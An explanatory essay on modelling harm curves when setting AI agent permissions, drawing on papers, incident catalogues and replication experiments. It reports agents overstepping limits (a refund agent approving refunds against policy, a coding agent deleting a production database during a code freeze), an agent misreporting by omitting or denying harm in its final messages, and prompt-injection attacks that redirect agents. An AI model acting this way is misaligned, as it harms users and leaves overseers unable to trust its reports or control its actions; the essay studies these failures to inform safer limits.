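# Finding the flat region of harm curves when setting AI agent permissions

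## What is a harm curve, and what would its flat region be?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools (such as a database query or a call to a payment system) and acts on the results. Most of these steps happen without a person approving them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of how such systems fail, defines them partly by the fact that people check on them far less often than they act. A mistake can therefore lead to a payment or a deleted file before anyone has seen it, so the people who deploy agents limit in advance what the agents can do.

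Loosening a limit on an AI agent makes it more useful but also lets it do more damage when it fails. A harm curve plots that damage against a single limit. If the curve has a flat region, where damage stays low before it starts to climb, an operator who knows where that region ends can raise the limit to that point with almost no loss of safety.

### A refund agent and its four limits

Customer refunds are a convenient example because companies already let agents handle them. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval as a suitable task because it involves judgement and exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. However, the Korean news site Digital Today reported an IBM vice president's account of a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. Amla's *Preventing agentic AI drift* (2026) describes what appears to be the same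 case, in which a customer talked the agent into a refund and then left a positive public review, after which the agent granted refunds more freely.

Picture an invented online shop whose standard order costs $40. Its agent chats with customers, looks up their orders and pays refunds from an account that holds $20,000. The shop has set four limits, or operating parameters:

- **Spending limit.** The agent may refund one standard order, $40, in full or not at all.
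- **Access scope.** It can read only the orders of the customer it is talking to.
- **Action rate.** It may pay at most twenty refunds an hour.
- **Reversibility.** This is the share of its actions that someone can undo. The shop holds every refund for a day before the money leaves, so staff can cancel all of them.

A permission level is one combination of these four settings. Changing any of them changes the agent's permission level, even though the model is the same.

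The limits interact. Twenty refunds an hour at $40 each come to $800 an hour, or $19,200 a day, which is nearly the whole account. A limit on each action doesn't control the total, so the shop also needs a cumulative cap on what the agent may spend in, for example, a day. Access scope sets the blast radius, which is everything an action could reach and damage, counted in records, accounts, systems or money. Reversibility on paper differs from recoverability, which is the chance that someone notices a harmful action in time and can undo it. If the staff check refunds only once a week, most bad refunds will clear a one-day hold before anyone sees them.

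In its guide, OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool's risk as low, medium or high by similar criteria: whether it can write or only read, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs, and how much money is at stake. The list omits pace, although the guide elsewhere recommends a limit on retries and actions.

### Which damage goes on the vertical axis

"Damage" can mean several quantities, and people often switch between them without noticing. Severity is the size of the loss when a failure happens. Expected harm is the probability of failure multiplied by the average severity. Tail loss is the average loss in the worst runs, here the worst 1%.

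These can change independently. In the invented figures below, one run is one conversation, and a failure is an undeserved refund that leaves the account.

| Permission level | Failures per 1,000 conversations | Average severity | Expected harm per conversation | Tail loss (worst 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 or nothing, one-day hold | 100 | $40 | $4 | $40 |
| Any sum up to $250, one-day hold | 100 | $40 | $4 | $220 |
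| $40 or nothing, no hold | 200 | $40 | $8 | $40 |

In the second row, the shop lets the agent choose the refund amount. Most customers who persuade it now accept a partial refund, so ninety of the failures cost $20 each and the other ten cost $220 each. The total is still $4,000, so average severity and expected harm are unchanged, but the tail loss is more than five times what it was. In the third row, the shop removes the hold and twice as many bad refunds get through, but only expected harm changes.

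An operator who plotted only average severity would see a flat line across all three permission levels and might conclude that none of these changes mattered. The right axis depends on who bears the loss. A large shop can treat expected harm as a running cost, but a small shop that a single bad day could ruin has to look at the tail. The curve also depends on what counts as a run. If an agent repeats one error in fifty conversations, the shop has fifty small losses when it counts by conversation and one large loss when it counts by day.

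### The shapes a curve can take

Suppose the shop measures the severity of failures at four spending limits. Here are five invented curves it might find, all with the same loss at $400.

| Shape | Limit $50 | Limit $100 | Limit $200 | Limit $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $20 | $40 | $80 | $160 |
| Convex | $2.50 | $10 | $40 | $160 |
| Concave | $57 | $80 | $113 | $160 |
| Step | $5 | $5 | $160 | $160 |
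| Levels off at the top | $50 | $100 | $160 | $160 |

On the linear curve, every extra dollar of permission adds the same harm. A convex curve gets steeper as the limit rises. In the table, each doubling of the limit quadruples the loss. A concave curve gets less steep, so the first dollars of permission add the most harm, which is a problem for anyone who wants to start with a low limit. The step curve stays at a $5 loss and then jumps somewhere between limits of $100 and $200. The last curve rises and then levels off. This would happen if no order in the shop cost more than $160, because an agent cannot refund more than the customer paid, whatever its limit. Real curves may combine several of these shapes, such as a level start, a steep middle and a level top. Theory is needed to explain why a particular shape arises. Telling the shapes apart requires experiments at several limits, because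 a single test at $400 would fit all five.

A flat region is a range of values over which raising a parameter adds almost no harm. If H(x) is the harm when the parameter is set to x, the range from a to b is flat when H(b) − H(a) is no larger than a tolerance the operator fixed beforehand. A threshold is the value at which harm jumps or begins to rise much faster.

The tolerance matters most for the convex curve, where the loss is the square of the limit divided by 1,000. Doubling the limit always quadruples the loss, whether the limit goes from $5 to $10 or from $200 to $400. The first increase looks flat on a chart whose vertical axis runs to $160, because it raises the loss only from 2.5 cents to 10 cents. The curve has no threshold, only a range that is flat enough for a given purpose, and the end of that range moves whenever the operator picks another tolerance. The step's threshold,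 by contrast, is a property of the curve itself, so everyone who measures carefully enough will find it in the same place.

### Level because little is lost, or because everything is

Two of the curves in the table are flat between $200 and $400 because the damage has already happened by $200, so their flatness is no reason to grant $400.

The refund account shows this more starkly. Suppose an attacker gains control of the agent and drains as much money as possible. With $20,000 in the account, raising the daily cap from $20,000 to $100,000 doesn't change the loss, so a test confined to that range would produce a harm curve that is flat at $20,000. Only a flat stretch at the low end, where the loss is small, is a reason to grant permission. The operator can usually tell the two apart by the height of the curve. If the height is hard to judge, the operator can lower the limit a long way and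 measure again. Cutting the cap from $20,000 to $2,000 would reduce the loss by nine tenths, whereas a cut inside a low flat region would barely change it.

A harm curve varies one parameter and holds the others fixed, so a stretch may also be flat only because another limit is preventing further harm. With a daily cap of $2,000, raising the limit on a single refund from $2,000 to $5,000 makes no difference. Without the cap, that stretch would no longer be flat. The shop has found a safe permission level with the cap in place, but it would be a mistake to record that "$5,000 refunds are harmless".

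### Money is a scale, access is a set

Spending and action rate both have a natural order and no significant gaps. For example, $50 is always more than $40, and $45 lies between them. Reversibility is also a number, the share of actions that can be undone, but a higher share means a weaker permission, so it is easier to plot the share that nobody can undo.

Access is different, because an administrator grants it one permission at a time. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks and IT systems, represents the tools an agent may use as a set, divided into tools that read, tools that propose a change and tools that execute one. It represents the agent's budgets for tool calls, text, time and risk as numbers.

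Suppose the refund agent could be given any of three grants: reading all orders, paying refunds, and changing the bank account to which a customer's refund goes. That makes eight combinations, and many of them can't be ranked by power. For example, an agent that can read orders is not clearly more or less powerful than one that can edit bank details. Drawing a harm curve therefore requires choosing an order in which to add the grants, and the curve's shape depends on that order. An agent that can only pay refunds exposes the shop to undeserved refunds of $40, and one that can only edit bank details can't move money from the refund account. An agent with both grants can send other people's refunds to a thief, so the jump in harm comes with whichever of the two the shop adds second.

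An operator can stay a safe distance below a spending threshold because it is an amount. An access threshold is a particular grant or, as here, a pair of grants, so the operator can't stay slightly below it and must either withhold one of the pair or accept the jump. Access can be measured numerically by counting the records or dollars the agent can reach, but it still grows in large steps.

### Autonomy levels and assigned scores

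Published frameworks rarely draw a harm curve. They rank agents by how freely they act and assume that the damage rises with the rank.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels of autonomy named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only read the logs and press an emergency stop. The essay treats autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability and tools. For example, an agent with only a calculator can run unsupervised. Autonomy is therefore not a fifth limit to add to the list, but mostly a description of how often a person can intervene before a decision takes effect. The essay links more autonomy with more risk, except that a level-four agent whose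 user can simply approve its actions is about as risky as a level-five agent, which doesn't ask for approval. The harm curve would be flat between those two levels because the approval step adds almost no protection.

Bilal and colleagues describe a ladder of four rungs, from a read-only assistant up to a controller that changes live systems on its own, and attach a design rule to it: "autonomy raises failure severity". They call the rule "qualitative rather than an empirical measurement" and derive it from the tools on each rung. The argument is sound as far as it goes, since an agent that cannot change a configuration cannot wreck one. But it only ranks the rungs by severity. Severity might rise evenly, or it might stay flat from the first rung to the second and jump at the fourth. The survey could not have settled this from its sources. Of the thirteen working systems it covers, five could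 propose or carry out limited changes, and none demonstrated broad, independently checked control at the top rung.

Assigned ratings have a similar weakness. Syed and colleagues grade twelve kinds of agent failure by the scope of the harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy and the chance of detecting the problem beforehand. They rate five as Critical and seven as High. They call the grades "author-assigned illustrative assessments", made with typical high-stakes settings in mind, and say that nobody has validated them as risk scores. The grades could not show a low flat region even if one existed, because a loop of 10,000 unintended software calls and the deletion of active files are both rated High.

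A score calculated from a formula can look more like a measurement. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) score financial agents as 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T. I is the impact of a failure from 1 to 10, which the business owner assigns, A is autonomy from 1 to 5, and T is the sum of weights for the agent's tools, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for an irreversible action such as a wire transfer. Suppose the shop's owner gives the refund agent an impact of 5, and the agent has two internal reading tools and one irreversible payment tool, so T is 6. The agent scores 5.4 at autonomy 1, and each further level adds 3 points, up to 17.4 at level 5. The line is straight because the formula multiplies impact by autonomy, and it would be straight whatever the facts about refunds were. The formula does have one flat stretch, because T is capped at 20. An agent with forty internal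 reading tools therefore scores the same as one with sixty. Narayanan and Nagaraj describe the cap as a design parameter for their simulation, which a real institution would have to calibrate on its own data.

Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, come closer to observation. They took 157 records of agents at work and rewrote them to change one risk factor at a time, such as the amount of harm in the action, the number of people it affected, or whether it could be reviewed beforehand or undone. Each original record serves as a matched control, identical except that it lacks the suspected cause of harm. Twenty models chose the next action. When Shang and colleagues removed review before execution, 52.3% of the cases in which the models had acted safely became unsafe. This suggests that a permission can change the probability of failure, which is the first half of expected harm,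 as well as how much harm each failure does. However, the judges marked each action only as safe or unsafe, so the result does not measure harm in money. It also compares only two settings, with and without review, which is too few to show whether the curve is a straight line or a step.

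## What shapes does theory predict?

Theory can narrow down the possible shapes before anyone runs a test. It splits expected harm into factors, and the shape of the curve depends on which factors change when the operator raises a limit.

### Three factors from credit risk

A bank estimates the expected loss on a loan by multiplying three numbers: the chance that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt it will then fail to recover, and the amount outstanding at the time. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply the same method to agents. The two economists work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in their own names. Their formula is:

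expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Severity in this formula is the magnitude of the damage times (1 − ψ). Recoverability, ψ, is the chance of catching the action in time and undoing it. For irreversible harm ψ is zero, and Nagaraj and Lee prove that, under their assumptions, only prevention reduces such harm. Blast radius includes permissions that are normally unused, because an attacker may activate them.

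Suppose the invented refund shop faces a 2% chance each day that a customer talks the agent into approving refunds it should refuse. Each refund is $40, the agent can reach 50 orders, and staff cancel nine in ten of the bad refunds in time. Expected harm is 0.02 × $40 × 0.1 × 50, or $4 a day. If the shop lets the agent reach 100 orders and nothing else changes, expected harm doubles to $8. When raising a limit increases only one factor, and does so proportionally, expected harm rises in a straight line with no threshold.

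### More steps alone do not bend the curve upwards

The probability factor depends on how long the agent works before someone checks on it. Let h, the hazard, be the chance of a harmful action at each step, and T the number of steps before the check. The agent gets through one step safely with probability 1 − h and through all T steps safely with probability (1 − h)^T. The chance of at least one harmful action is therefore 1 − (1 − h)^T.

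T should count only the steps at which harm is possible. For this reason, *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), an analysis of agents that overlook safety constraints during long tasks, counts "safety-critical opportunities" rather than turns of dialogue. If the refund agent exchanges thirty messages with a customer and makes one decision about money, T is 1.

When h is small, doubling T raises the probability slightly less than proportionally, not more than proportionally as Nagaraj and Lee write. The table uses the two hazards from their simulation, 0.004 for ordinary conditions and 0.18 for an agent under attack.

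| Steps | Chance of harm, h = 0.004 | Chance of harm, h = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.7% | 90.8% |
| 24 | 9.2% | 99.1% |
| 48 | 17.5% | 99.99% |
| 96 | 31.9% | nearly 100% |

Each step adds less to the chance that a run has gone wrong than the step before, because fewer runs are left that haven't already gone wrong. If an operator counts every harmful action instead, the expected number is h × T, which is proportional to the number of steps and doubles from 0.048 at 12 steps to 0.096 at 24. A constant hazard therefore gives a concave or straight curve, never a convex one. The curve in the right-hand column is almost level only because the attack has nearly always succeeded by step 12.

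### Whether the hazard itself rises

The curve could still be convex if each step were riskier than the last. If the hazard starts at 0.04% and rises by 0.04 percentage points with each step, the chance of harm is 3.1% over 12 steps and 11.3% over 24 steps, 3.7 times as much.

Most of the research on this question concerns failed tasks, a much wider category than harm. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a constant hazard in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by analogy with radioactive decay. He withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to data on tasks of different lengths and found a falling hazard for every model.

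*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such data cannot settle the matter, because they mix easy tasks with hard ones. If half of all tasks carry a 20% hazard at every step and the other half 1%, the average hazard at the first step is 10.5%. By the eleventh step most of the hard tasks have failed, so the average among the surviving tasks is 3%, even though each task's hazard has stayed the same.

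To see what happens within a task, Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of arithmetic in which a program could check every step. If the hazard were constant or falling, the chance of completing 48 steps would be at least the square of the chance of completing 24. In the first experiment, with 100 chains and eight attempts at each, Qwen3-8B's chance of completing 48 steps was about 50 percentage points below that minimum on average. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, fell short by 13 points on longer chains. Qwen3-8B also got the first 24 steps right less often in longer tasks, in 573 of 800 runs when the task went on to step 48 compared with 697 of 800 when it ended at step 24. Zhao attributes most of this drop to the longer input, based on follow-up experiments. If that carries over to other work, an operator who allows longer tasks raises the hazard even before the extra steps begin.

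Other experiments had similar results. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on synthetic tasks and found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) suggests one reason for the decline. When the researchers planted more errors in a model's record of its earlier work, the model made more errors later. This happened with larger models too.

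All of these are puzzles, in which errors are harmless. The closest evidence on harmful behaviour points towards a concave curve. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an automated attacker tried to push agents into unsafe behaviour across 180 scenarios. Raising the limit from four turns to ten increased the share of unsafe episodes only from 43.3% to 49.4%. A constant hazard that gave 43.3% at four turns would have given about 76% at ten if every conversation had run its full length. However, some ended early, and in some scenarios the agent may never give way. Failures from accumulated errors rose faster, from 62.9% to 80.0%, but a constant hazard would have raised those to 92%. On this evidence, a rising hazard could plausibly make the curve convex for long chains of dependent work, but it doesn't explain well how agents yield to attackers.

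### Factors that rise together

A more general source of convexity is a permission that changes several factors at once. Suppose the refund shop lets its agent handle orders from a partner shop. The agent can now refund twice as many orders, and twice as many customers try to get refunds they aren't owed. Staff know the partner's orders less well, so they cancel eight in ten bad refunds instead of nine. Expected harm is now 0.04 × $40 × 0.2 × 100, or $32 a day, eight times the original $4.

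Lowering recoverability from 0.9 to 0.8 doubles the share of the damage that nobody recovers, even though it looks like the smallest of the three changes. A drop from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise that share by only a fifth. A shop that relies on catching nearly everything is therefore very sensitive to a slight decline in its checks.

If all three factors rose in proportion to the limit, harm would grow with the cube of the limit. Raising the limit from 10% to 20% of its maximum would add 0.7% of the maximum harm, and raising it from 90% to 100% would add 27%. Like the shop's convex curve, this one looks flat at the low end but has no threshold. The curve must eventually level off, because the probability and the unrecovered share cannot exceed 1 and the agent cannot lose more than the account holds.

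A higher action rate can change several factors in this way, since a faster agent reaches more accounts before anyone notices and overloaded reviewers catch less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple formula for a related case, where harm depends on the share a of an agent's actions that nobody reviews. Harm is proportional to a × (1 + βa), where β measures how far errors spread through actions that were themselves unreviewed. With β = 1, going from half of all actions unreviewed to all of them multiplies harm by 2.7. The curve is convex only because the formula assumes that errors spread, and it becomes a straight line when β = 0. The formula is a conceptual model and isn't based on any estimate.

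### One trigger for all the factors

Multiplying the average of each factor gives the right answer only if the factors vary independently. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the factors are not independent for agents, because a single attack can induce harmful actions, suppress detection and widen the agent's access at once. Banks call a similar problem wrong-way risk, where a borrower owes the most when it is least able to pay.

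Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 episodes of a customer-service agent, each with twelve steps at which the agent could do harm. Attacks occurred in 3% of episodes, where they raised the hazard per step from 0.004 to 0.18, cut recoverability from 0.85 to 0.25 and multiplied the blast radius by 2.5. By the formulas above, an attack makes a harmful action 19 times as likely and the unrecovered share of losses five times as large. Combined with the larger blast radius, this gives an attacked episode about 240 times the expected harm of an ordinary one, for losses that staff could in principle recover.

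Treating the factors as independent gave an expected loss of $838 per episode. The true average in the simulation was $1,775, just over twice as much. The 99.9% quantile, the loss that only one episode in a thousand exceeds, was $373,084, or 210 times the average. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of episodes. Nagaraj and Lee chose the parameters to illustrate the structure and did not estimate them from any deployment, so none of these figures is a forecast for a real agent. But whenever bad values tend to occur together, treating the factors as independent understates the expected loss, and it understates the largest losses even more.

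A common trigger does not bend every harm curve, though. If a higher spending limit only scales up the loss, ordinary and attacked episodes both become proportionally more expensive, and the line gets steeper but stays straight. The curve turns upwards when the permission also gives the attacker a way in or makes the attack worse. Letting the refund agent read attachments from strangers could do this, because attacks would become more frequent on an agent that can already make payments. A test with only honest customers would miss the effect and show a flat line.

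### Failures that cause further failures

The factors so far describe one harmful action. Some failures cause others: an agent writes a false entry into a shared record, for example, and other agents act on it. Let b be the average number of new failures that each failure causes directly. One initial failure leads to b more, those lead to b² more, and so on. When b is below 1, the expected total is

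1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1/(1 − b).

We can check the sum by multiplying it by b, which gives the same series without its first term, 1. The total minus b times the total therefore equals 1. Filimonov and Sornette used the formula in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) to count market events that earlier events had triggered.

| New failures per failure (b) | Expected total |
|---|---|
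| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

Of these mechanisms, this one comes closest to the curve an operator would hope for, which starts low and nearly flat, then climbs steeply. Raising b from 0.1 to 0.3 adds about a third of a failure, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds ninety. The climb happens at b = 1 regardless of the operator's tolerance, so this is a true threshold.

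Cascade sizes vary widely around these averages. If the number of new failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent rare events, then at b = 0.9 about 41% of initial failures cause nothing further. A minority of very large cascades raises the average to ten. Someone who saw only a handful of failures, all of which stopped quickly, could easily conclude that b was small.

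When b is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value, and a cascade stops only when it runs out of agents to affect or someone intervenes. Nagaraj and Lee calculate how far a cascade spreads in a large fleet of randomly connected agents. It affects a negligible share of the fleet when b is below 1, but once b exceeds 1, a large cascade becomes possible and affects a share S that satisfies S = 1 − e^(−bS). That share is 18% at b = 1.1, 58% at b = 1.5 and 80% at b = 2.

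The same mathematics applies to an agent that may create helpers and pass on its authority to act. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) separates the helpers an agent creates from those it authorises to take irreversible actions. Only the number of authorised helpers matters for harm. If each agent creates five helpers and authorises 10% of them, the average number of authorised helpers per agent is 0.5, and the expected total number of agents with authority, including the first, is 2. If each agent authorises 18%, the average rises to 0.9 and the expected total to 10. At 20%, the average reaches 1 and the expected total is infinite.

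Wang then asks how much safer the whole tree of agents becomes when each agent is more reliable. The table shows the results of Wang's formulas when the number of authorised helpers follows a Poisson distribution. The last two columns give the chance of at least one catastrophe anywhere in the tree.

| Helpers authorised per agent | If each agent's risk is 1 in 10,000 | If each agent's risk is 1 in 1,000,000 |
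|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 58% |

Below the threshold, making each agent a hundred times more reliable makes the whole tree a hundred times safer. At the threshold, it makes the tree only ten times safer, and above it, it barely helps, because a tree that keeps growing will eventually contain a failure. Wang's stylised model lets the tree grow without end. Any cap on depth removes the 58% floor, although a capped tree is not necessarily safe. The model also treats the agents' failures as independent. A defect shared by all of them would create a floor even below the threshold.

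### Why variation costs extra on a convex curve

A harm curve shows the damage at a fixed setting, but in practice the exposure behind a setting varies. On the shop's convex curve, where the loss is the square of the limit divided by 1,000, a limit of $200 gives a loss of $40. If the limit instead depends on the customer's history, so that half of the customers get $100 and the other half $300, the average limit is still $200. But the losses are then $10 and $90, so the variation alone raises the average loss by $10, to $50.

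This is an instance of Jensen's inequality: on a convex curve, the average of the losses is at least as large as the loss at the average setting. On a straight line the two are equal, and on a concave curve variation lowers the average loss. On a step, the effect depends on whether the variation crosses the step. For example, if the loss is $5 below a limit of $150 and $160 above it, limits that alternate evenly between $60 and $140 produce the same $5 average loss as a steady $100 limit. Limits that alternate evenly between $40 and $160 also average $100, but their average loss is $82.50.

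*Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (Taleb and Douady, 2012) defines fragility in terms of this sensitivity to variation. The definition uses a central outcome, Ω, and a much worse one, K. The average shortfall below Ω, written s⁻, measures how widely the bad outcomes spread. The part of that shortfall from outcomes worse than K, written ξ, measures the tail. Fragility is the rate at which ξ grows as s⁻ grows, or ∂ξ/∂s⁻, so something is fragile if its worst losses grow quickly when its circumstances become a little more variable.

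Taleb and Douady then prove a link between this definition and the shape of the curve. When an outside stress drives the losses, a harm curve that bends upwards in the bad tail makes the losses more fragile than the stress itself. (They plot losses as negative gains, so in their text the same curve is concave.) The bend has to lie near the extreme stress level, not near the normal operating point, so a limit in the middle of a flat region can still be fragile if ordinary variation sometimes carries the agent past the end of that region.

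Taleb and Douady also argue that things that have lasted must respond very little to small shocks. The earth has close to 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day, and if each one damaged a house in proportion to the earthquake's strength, the house would have collapsed long ago. Likewise, a one-millimetre fall must do far less than its proportional share of the damage of a thirty-foot fall, or the repeated small impacts of walking would kill us. This is a good argument that harm curves start flat for houses and people, because they have already survived many small shocks. A newly deployed agent has no such history, so its operator cannot assume that its curve starts flat just because many others do.

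Not knowing where the step is has the same effect on expected loss as varying the limit. An operator who sets a steady limit of $120, but believes the step is equally likely to be at $100 or $200, faces an expected loss of $82.50. This is the same as for the shop whose limits vary from one side of a known step to the other.

### The position of the threshold

Theory puts the threshold of a cascade at b = 1, but operators don't set b directly. They set dollar amounts, grants and refunds per hour, and nothing in the formulas converts a $200 limit into a value of b, h or ψ. Nagaraj and Lee describe this calibration as the central open problem. Estimating the values from past incidents is hard because harmful actions are rare and a competent attacker tries to make past frequencies a bad guide.

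We can estimate b when events are plentiful and precisely timestamped. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) fits a cascade model to message data from the exchange operator CME and finds a value of about 0.8, which implies clusters of about five messages. An agent operator would need comparable records of which failures followed from which. Even then, small errors matter near the threshold. An error of 0.05 either way puts the expected total anywhere between 7 and 20 failures if the estimate is 0.9, but between 1.3 and 1.5 if it is 0.3.

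## What do recorded incidents and their replications show?

Theory does not determine the dollar amount or the grant at which harm starts to rise, so an operator needs data, and past failures are an obvious source. Three research groups published catalogues of such failures in 2026. One group also rebuilt many of the incidents as experiments, which give an operator more information than the catalogues.

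### What the catalogues contain

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) list 487 events that became public between 2022 and 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability databases, company disclosures and court records, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates. They required every entry to have a source they could open and a quotation from it. In 336 entries a generative AI system took the action itself, and in 81 of those (24%) somebody suffered a real loss. Most of the others are demonstrations, in which researchers showed that an attack would work.

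In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied failures between agents and the people who use or encounter them. They started with 3,754 records from two public repositories and kept 695. They define agents broadly, so the set includes companion chatbots and Tesla's Autopilot as well as programs that delete files or buy things.

The catalogue of the ROGUE-AI project at Texas A&M University is smaller and stricter. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026 and kept 199 that they could verify and in which an action chosen by the agent caused the harm. Of these, 72 harmed someone outside a test, and 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products.

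The real losses and the demonstrated attacks have very different causes. Prompt injection, in which planted text in a web page or email redirects the agent, accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only 2 of the 72 real incidents. Sixty-two of the 72 had no attacker. In 23 of the 72, the agent acted on the wrong target, as when a coding agent removed the live systems of DataTalks.Club or a wallet agent sent tokens in the wrong unit. Another 21 involved "unchecked authority", where the agent took a high-impact step that a human organisation would have restricted with a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope. An operator who set limits only with attackers in mind would have missed most of the recorded losses.

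### Why counting incidents gives no harm curve

None of the catalogues counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose 10,000 shops let their refund agents pay up to $50, another 100 shops allow up to $500, and each group has five reported incidents. The rate per shop is a hundred times higher at $500, but a catalogue would show only that there were five incidents at each limit. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues warn against estimating failure rates from their registry.

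The registry also has no data on permissions, as its field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487 entries. The sources gave too little information about the agent's authority, the reversibility of its actions and the size of financial losses for Kumar and colleagues to analyse any of them. The public record therefore has little data for either axis of a harm curve. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that incident reports rarely describe approval requirements or the scope of action consistently, so they sorted their cases into two bands, 453 with low autonomy and 242 with high. An agent whose user approves a plan in advance falls into the same band as one whose user only reads a summary afterwards.

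Severe cases are also more likely to become public, while failures that a company catches internally rarely do. This can create a false threshold. Suppose journalists cover only losses above $10,000. An agent capped at $1,000 in total could fail every day without appearing in the news, while one capped at $50,000 would appear whenever it lost more than $10,000. A chart of reported losses against caps would be empty up to $10,000 and then show large losses. This would look like a flat region followed by a jump, but the journalists' cutoff would have caused the jump.

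One set of figures in the registry resembles a harm curve. The share of entries with a real loss is 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that must ask before a consequential step, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. The table splits those entries by how each event became public.

| Entries with a real loss | Assistant | Needs approval | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
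|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the wild and accidents | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |
| Researchers' disclosures and demonstrations | 1 of 76 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 117 | 2 of 26 |
| All | 7 of 83 | 2 of 25 | 40 of 169 | 32 of 59 |

The steep climb in the bottom row largely disappears in the two rows above it. Most entries about assistants come from researchers who demonstrated a weakness without hurting anyone, while more than half of the entries about fully autonomous agents come from real attacks and accidents. When Kumar and colleagues used the whole catalogue and gave every autonomy level the same mix of sources, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. These shares are not evidence of a flat region either, because the approval column contains only two real events. Even a perfect version of this table would show the share of published events that did damage, not the chance that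 a deployed agent does damage.

### The television series that an AI agent did not delete

Some reports in such catalogues are wrong about whether an agent was involved. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its premiere. Örn (2026) stated this as fact in the headline of *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, a summary on the news site Omni, but noted in the text that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown and knew nothing about any AI.

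TV4 then investigated and blamed human error. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the investigation found that AI played no part and that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, but the editing work was lost and the premiere moved to 2027. TV4's investigation was not independent, but the story it contradicted relied on anonymous accounts.

The correction did not fully replace the original story. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives the human-error explanation directly under its headline, but the article still describes an AI agent wiping the season. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* also gave a permission level, describing an unsupervised agent with access to the production server. Anyone plotting damage against access from headlines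 would have added a severe loss at the highest level of access.

Wang, Alam and colleagues compared each of their 253 reports with the most detailed source they could find. They corrected 76 reports, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. The sources contradicted two reports, including the television story.

### Rebuilding an incident with and without its cause

Even an accurate report usually names a cause without testing it. A deleted database might point to a careless model, excessive authority or a misunderstood task, and each of these calls for a different fix. ROGUE-AI treats the named cause as a hypothesis. For each incident, Wang, Alam and colleagues build a copy of the situation that contains the blamed hazard, called the incident condition, and a matched control that lacks only that hazard. The same model then attempts the same task in both. The effect of the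 hazard is

P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it).

Because the experimenters decide which copy contains the hazard, they can attribute a difference between the two rates to it, provided nothing else differs.

The main example is a well-known accident from July 2025, when a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the company SaaStr's production database, the one serving its live site. This happened during a code freeze, and the user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. Nobody had attacked the agent, and Replit's chief executive confirmed what had happened. The report attributed the deletion to the agent's development work sharing a database with the live site.

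In the rebuilt version, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search in a demonstration application, and the agent's standing instructions include a code freeze. According to a file in the project, the preview, test and production versions all use one database. The project's tests begin by recreating a table in that database, so an agent that repairs the search and then runs the tests, as a programmer normally would, wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database.

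Models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. The freeze, an instruction to change nothing, applied in both, so it was not enough to protect the data. The records survived in the control sessions because of where the tests wrote. Results differed greatly between models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna lost no records in 66 sessions with the hazard present.

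Several checks guard against a badly built pair of incident and control conditions. Before any real test, a scripted agent that behaves recklessly must cause the harm in the incident condition but not in the control. A program compares the files, tools and instructions in the two conditions, and a model from a different vendor checks that an ordinary way of doing the task leads to the hazard. After each session, code inspects the remaining files, database rows, payments and sent mail to determine whether harm occurred.

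The code does not use the agent's own account of what it did, which can be unreliable. In 77 of the 136 sessions in which Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm, so an operator who relied on those messages would have missed more than half of the failures.

### How often the models repeated the harm

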